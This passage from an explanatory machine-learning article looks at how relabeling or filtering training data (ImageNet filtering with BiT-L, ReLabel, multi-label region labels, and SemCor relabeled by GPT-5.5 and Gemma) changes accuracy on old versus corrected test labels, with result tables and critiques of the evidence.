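The other change was to delete training photographs with doubtful labels. The team split the training set into ten parts, trained the classifier BiT-L on nine of them and used it to label the tenth, then repeated this for each part. They removed every photograph whose original label differed from BiT-L's prediction, which left about 90% of the set.

The ten parts are necessary because a network can memorize its training labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on small images with known label errors until the networks reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. Comparing the networks' answers with the labels then exposed at most 1% of the errors on two human-labeled sets with 40% wrong labels.

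Beyer and colleagues trained each network for 90, 270 and 900 epochs. The figures are medians of three runs.

| Network and training | Old labels: 90 / 270 / 900 | ReaL: 90 / 270 / 900 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.0 / 76.9 / 75.9% | 82.5 / 82.9 / 81.6% |
| with sigmoid loss | 76.3 / 77.8 / 76.9% | 83.0 / 83.9 / 82.7% |
| with filtered data | 76.4 / 77.8 / 77.4% | 82.8 / 83.7 / 83.3% |
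| with both | 76.6 / 78.2 / 78.5% | 83.1 / 84.3 / 84.1% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 78.0 / 78.3 / 77.1% | 84.1 / 83.8 / 82.3% |
| with sigmoid loss | 78.5 / 78.7 / 77.4% | 84.6 / 84.3 / 82.7% |
| with filtered data | 78.6 / 79.6 / 79.0% | 84.4 / 85.0 / 84.4% |
| with both | 78.7 / 79.8 / 79.3% | 84.6 / 85.2 / 84.5% |

Filtering and the sigmoid loss both help at every training length. Filtering, with or without the sigmoid loss, helps most at 900 epochs, where standard training had lowered ReaL accuracy.

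Retraining is a much less convincing test of the old-rule explanation, because the gains are nearly the same on both sets of labels, which moves the network along the accuracy line rather than off it. At 900 epochs, the two changes together add 2.6 points on the old labels and 2.5 on ReaL for ResNet-50, and 2.2 on each for ResNet-152. Relative to the standard 90-epoch run, ResNet-50 with both changes and 270 epochs gains 2.2 points on the old labels and 1.8 on ReaL. Using a bigger network has a similar effect without any change in the labels. In the team's table of published models, ResNet-152 is ahead of ResNet-50 by 2.1 points on the old labels and 1.9 on ReaL.

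This makes sense because BiT-L learned from the old labels too, so the filter keeps labels that are wrong in a predictable way. It mostly removes labels that BiT-L could not have predicted, including scattered mistakes and correct labels for unusual photographs. For example, most validation photographs labeled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets. If the training photographs have the same mix, BiT-L will have learned to give domestic ferrets that label. The filter would then keep the domestic ferrets and might well delete the few correctly labeled photographs.

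Near-synonyms cause a similar problem. If BiT-L predicts "notebook" for a photograph labeled "laptop", the filter deletes the photograph even though its label is correct. The remaining labels follow the old rule more consistently.

In *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), Yun, Oh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on the photographs kept by Beyer and colleagues' filter. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on the old labels, stayed the same on ReaL and fell by 0.1 points on the expert labels from Shankar and colleagues. These differences are small, but they are consistent with a filter that sharpens the old labeling rule.

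Filtering can help a lot when wrong labels are common. Li, Fan and colleagues flagged suspicious examples by the pattern of changes each would make to the network's weights. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points across 22 combinations of dataset and network. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by no more than two points, so the gain depended on which examples were removed.

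### ReLabel: labels for parts of a photograph

Yun and colleagues replaced labels instead of deleting photographs, to address a problem that has little to do with annotators. Networks usually train on random crops, and each crop keeps the label of the whole photograph. A photograph labeled "ox" may also show a barn, and a crop of the barn alone is still labeled "ox". They estimate that 8% of random crops miss the labeled object completely.

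Their method, ReLabel, works as follows:

1. Take a strong classifier and remove the step that averages its features over the photograph. It then gives class scores for each cell of a 15 × 15 grid.
2. Run it once on every training photograph and store the five highest scores in each cell.
3. For each random crop in training, average the stored scores inside the crop and convert them to probabilities with softmax. A crop labeled "sheepdog" might become 60% terrier and 40% sheepdog.
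4. Train the new network to match those probabilities.

The classifier can identify several objects even though each training photograph had only one label. Similar photographs had different labels, so it learned to divide its probability among those labels.

ReLabel raised ResNet-50 from 77.5% to 78.9% on the old labels and from 83.6% to 85.0% on ReaL, a gain of 1.4 points on each. These equal gains do not show that the label rule caused the improvement, which could also come from correcting the crops or from distillation, in which a network improves by imitating a stronger one. Ordinary distillation from another large network reached 79.0% on the old labels but took nearly six times as much computation.

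In a control experiment, the ReLabel team reduced the grid to one machine-chosen label per photograph. Accuracy on the old labels was 77.5%, the same as with the original labels. It was 78.5% with several labels but no locations, and 78.4% with locations but a single label per crop. The team did not report the single-label control on ReaL, where a benefit from dropping the old rule would be easier to see.

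The quality of the labeling model matters too. With labels from a weak model, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 76.1%, lower than with the original labels. The team chose EfficientNet-L2, listed in the ReaL table as NoisyStudent-L2. It was also among the best models at predicting which of several valid labels ImageNet's makers had recorded, so its labels presumably reproduce some of the makers' labeling habits.

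### Several labels for every training photograph

Chen and colleagues gave all 1.28 million training photographs explicit sets of labels, with no human annotation. They wanted to stop the labeling model from reading the recorded label off the background, so they had it judge one object at a time:

1. Find objects without using any labels. An image network divides the photograph into patches, and software separates a group of similar patches from the rest. It then hides that object and looks for the next.
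2. Select the regions that match the recorded label, using ReLabel's stored scores. A region qualifies if its probability for that label is above 75%.
3. Train a small classifier on those regions alone.
4. Apply it to every region, and keep the highest probability that each class receives anywhere in the photograph.
5. Add the original label with a probability of 1.

At a confidence threshold of 50%, about a fifth of the training photographs have two or more labels. The team then trained five networks from scratch with a sigmoid loss. A vision transformer (ViT) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

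| Network | Old labels: single → multiple | ReaL: single → multiple | ImageNet-V2: single → multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 → 78.7% | 84.1 → 85.6% | 66.1 → 67.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3 → 80.2% | 84.7 → 86.7% | 68.2 → 69.2% |
| ViT-small | 81.4 → 82.0% | 87.0 → 88.1% | 70.7 → 72.2% |
| ViT-base | 83.7 → 83.4% | 88.2 → 88.8% | 73.6 → 73.9% |
| ViT-large | 84.6 → 84.3% | 88.6 → 89.3% | 74.7 → 74.9% |

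The largest gains are 2.0 points on ReaL and 1.5 on ImageNet-V2. More importantly for the explanation, every network gains 0.5 to 1.1 points more on ReaL than on the old labels. The two largest networks become less accurate on the old labels and more accurate on ReaL, as expected if they are unlearning the old rule.

Distillation is a weaker explanation here than it was for ReLabel. In the team's comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with ReLabel scored 0.2 points higher on the old test labels than one trained on the new labels, but 0.6 points lower on ReaL. Both methods draw on networks trained with outside photographs, so outside knowledge alone would not obviously make ReLabel better on one set of test labels and worse on the other.

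The evidence has some gaps. The single-label ViTs are published models, while the team trained the multi-label ones with slightly different software. The team also cropped the test photographs in two ways and reported each model's better result. With larger input images, ViT-large lost 0.7 points on the old labels and gained nothing on ReaL.

The original label also stays in every training set at full weight. A photograph of a school bus labeled "passenger car" can gain the label "school bus", but it keeps the wrong label too. These labels therefore work much better for photographs with several valid answers than for photographs whose original label was rejected.

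In shorter trials, the team left out the original label. Compared with ordinary training, training a ResNet-50 only on confident region labels lowered its accuracy on the old labels from 77.6% to 77.3% and raised its accuracy on ReaL from 84.1% to 84.6%. The old-rule explanation predicts both changes, though the drop amounts to only about 150 photographs.

A reviewer checked 50 validation photographs for which the region classifier had proposed labels beyond ReaL's and judged 74% of the added labels correct. A common mistake was to give an object with no ImageNet class the label of the nearest class, such as calling any stuffed toy a "teddy bear". Because each region gets one label, the method also tends to miss pairs like "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

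### Relabeling a training corpus for word senses

In the word-sense comparison, older systems trained on the SemCor corpus gained much less from corrected test labels than language models did. Philippov and colleagues asked whether SemCor's own labels were limiting those systems. They had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 items for $866, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B do the same for $155. Each model was given the word in context and chose a sense from WordNet's list. GPT-5.5 disagreed with SemCor on 21.3% of the items and Gemma on 21.9%, and both disagreed most often on verbs.

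The team then retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, changing only the training labels. People had labeled both test sets below before either language model existed.

| System | Raganato: SemCor / GPT-5.5 / Gemma labels | Maru: SemCor / GPT-5.5 / Gemma labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 / 81.1 / 79.8% | 77.2 / 83.3 / 82.9% |
| ESCHER | 79.6 / 82.4 / 81.6% | 79.3 / 84.8 / 83.5% |
| ConSeC | 81.6 / 84.1 / 84.1% | 82.3 / 87.6 / 87.5% |

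The gains with GPT-5.5's labels are 2.4 to 3.4 points on the Raganato set and 5.3 to 6.2 on the Maru set. They are even larger on lexEN, but GPT-5.5 also selected which lexEN labels people would review, so Philippov and colleagues treat that result only as confirmation.

They attribute the larger gains on the Maru set to its cleaner labels, but part of the difference probably comes from the choice of items. The full Raganato set has 7,253 items, including words with only one sense. Relabeling cannot help on those words, and the Maru set leaves them out. BEM's gain on the Raganato set amounts to about 247 more correct answers. If all 247 were among the Maru set's 4,917 items, they would add 5.0 points there, most of BEM's 6.2-point gain.

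Philippov and colleagues also argue that the systems did not merely learn to imitate GPT-5.5, because imitation should have lowered their accuracy on the original Raganato labels. This does not quite follow, because GPT-5.5 is more accurate than BEM even on those labels, so a system that imitated it faithfully would also improve.

A better control examines one labeling habit, choosing the sense that WordNet lists first. SemCor's annotators chose it for 73.7% of items, and GPT-5.5 chose it for 68.1%. If SemCor had taught the systems to overuse the first sense, retraining on GPT-5.5's labels should help mainly where another sense is right, and it did. Accuracy on those items rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points across the three systems and two test sets, while accuracy on first-sense items fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Simply avoiding the first sense would also produce a gain and a loss, but not necessarily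 the overall improvement that all three systems showed.

This is the most direct evidence that models learn the labeling habits in their training data and that retraining on new labels can remove them. However, each baseline system was trained only once. No lexicographer checked the relabeled corpus either, so nobody knows how many of the 21% were errors.

### Choosing what to change

Filtering suits a training set with many scattered mistakes. The sigmoid loss adds almost no computation, but it is most useful when the photographs have several labels each. If the class definitions have changed, somebody has to relabel the data, because a classifier learns only from its training labels and the old ones don't reflect the new definitions. A language model can at least take the new definitions as input, as GPT-5.5 did with WordNet's.

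People can review only the doubtful cases, as a middle option between relabeling everything and relabeling nothing. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) have people correct discrepancies in labels from vision-language models, then train on the corrections and the machine labels together. As with lexEN, people never see mistakes that raise no disagreement.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than starting again. After 20 more epochs on the labels from Chen and colleagues, ResNet-101 reached 86.6% on ReaL, almost the same as training from scratch. Fine-tuning still required new labels for the whole training set.

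A small set of human labels can guide revisions to the training labels. Chen and colleagues used ReaL to find classes that often apply to the same object, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When a training image had only one label from such a pair, they added the other. Because ReaL had informed the training labels, it was no longer an independent test. On the relabeled ImageNet-V2, which was still independent, one version of this step raised ResNet-101 from 82.3% to 83.2% but ResNet-50 only from 81.0% to 81.1%.

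Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a set of 400,000 scanned documents. They corrected the labels and also dealt with duplicates and with identification codes that revealed the correct labels. The 13 models they retrained were then 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate than in the original condition. Because that gain combines the effects of all the repairs, it is hard to tell how much came from the corrected labels.

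The human labels from Volkov and colleagues would allow a cleaner test on ImageNet, even though they cover only the validation photographs. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model on half of those photographs, one with the old labels and one with the new, and score both on the other half under each set of labels. Both copies would get the same amount of training, so only the training labels would differ. The test half would include about 2,000 photographs whose old labels were rejected, enough to show whether the model trained on the new labels predicts the rejected ones less often.
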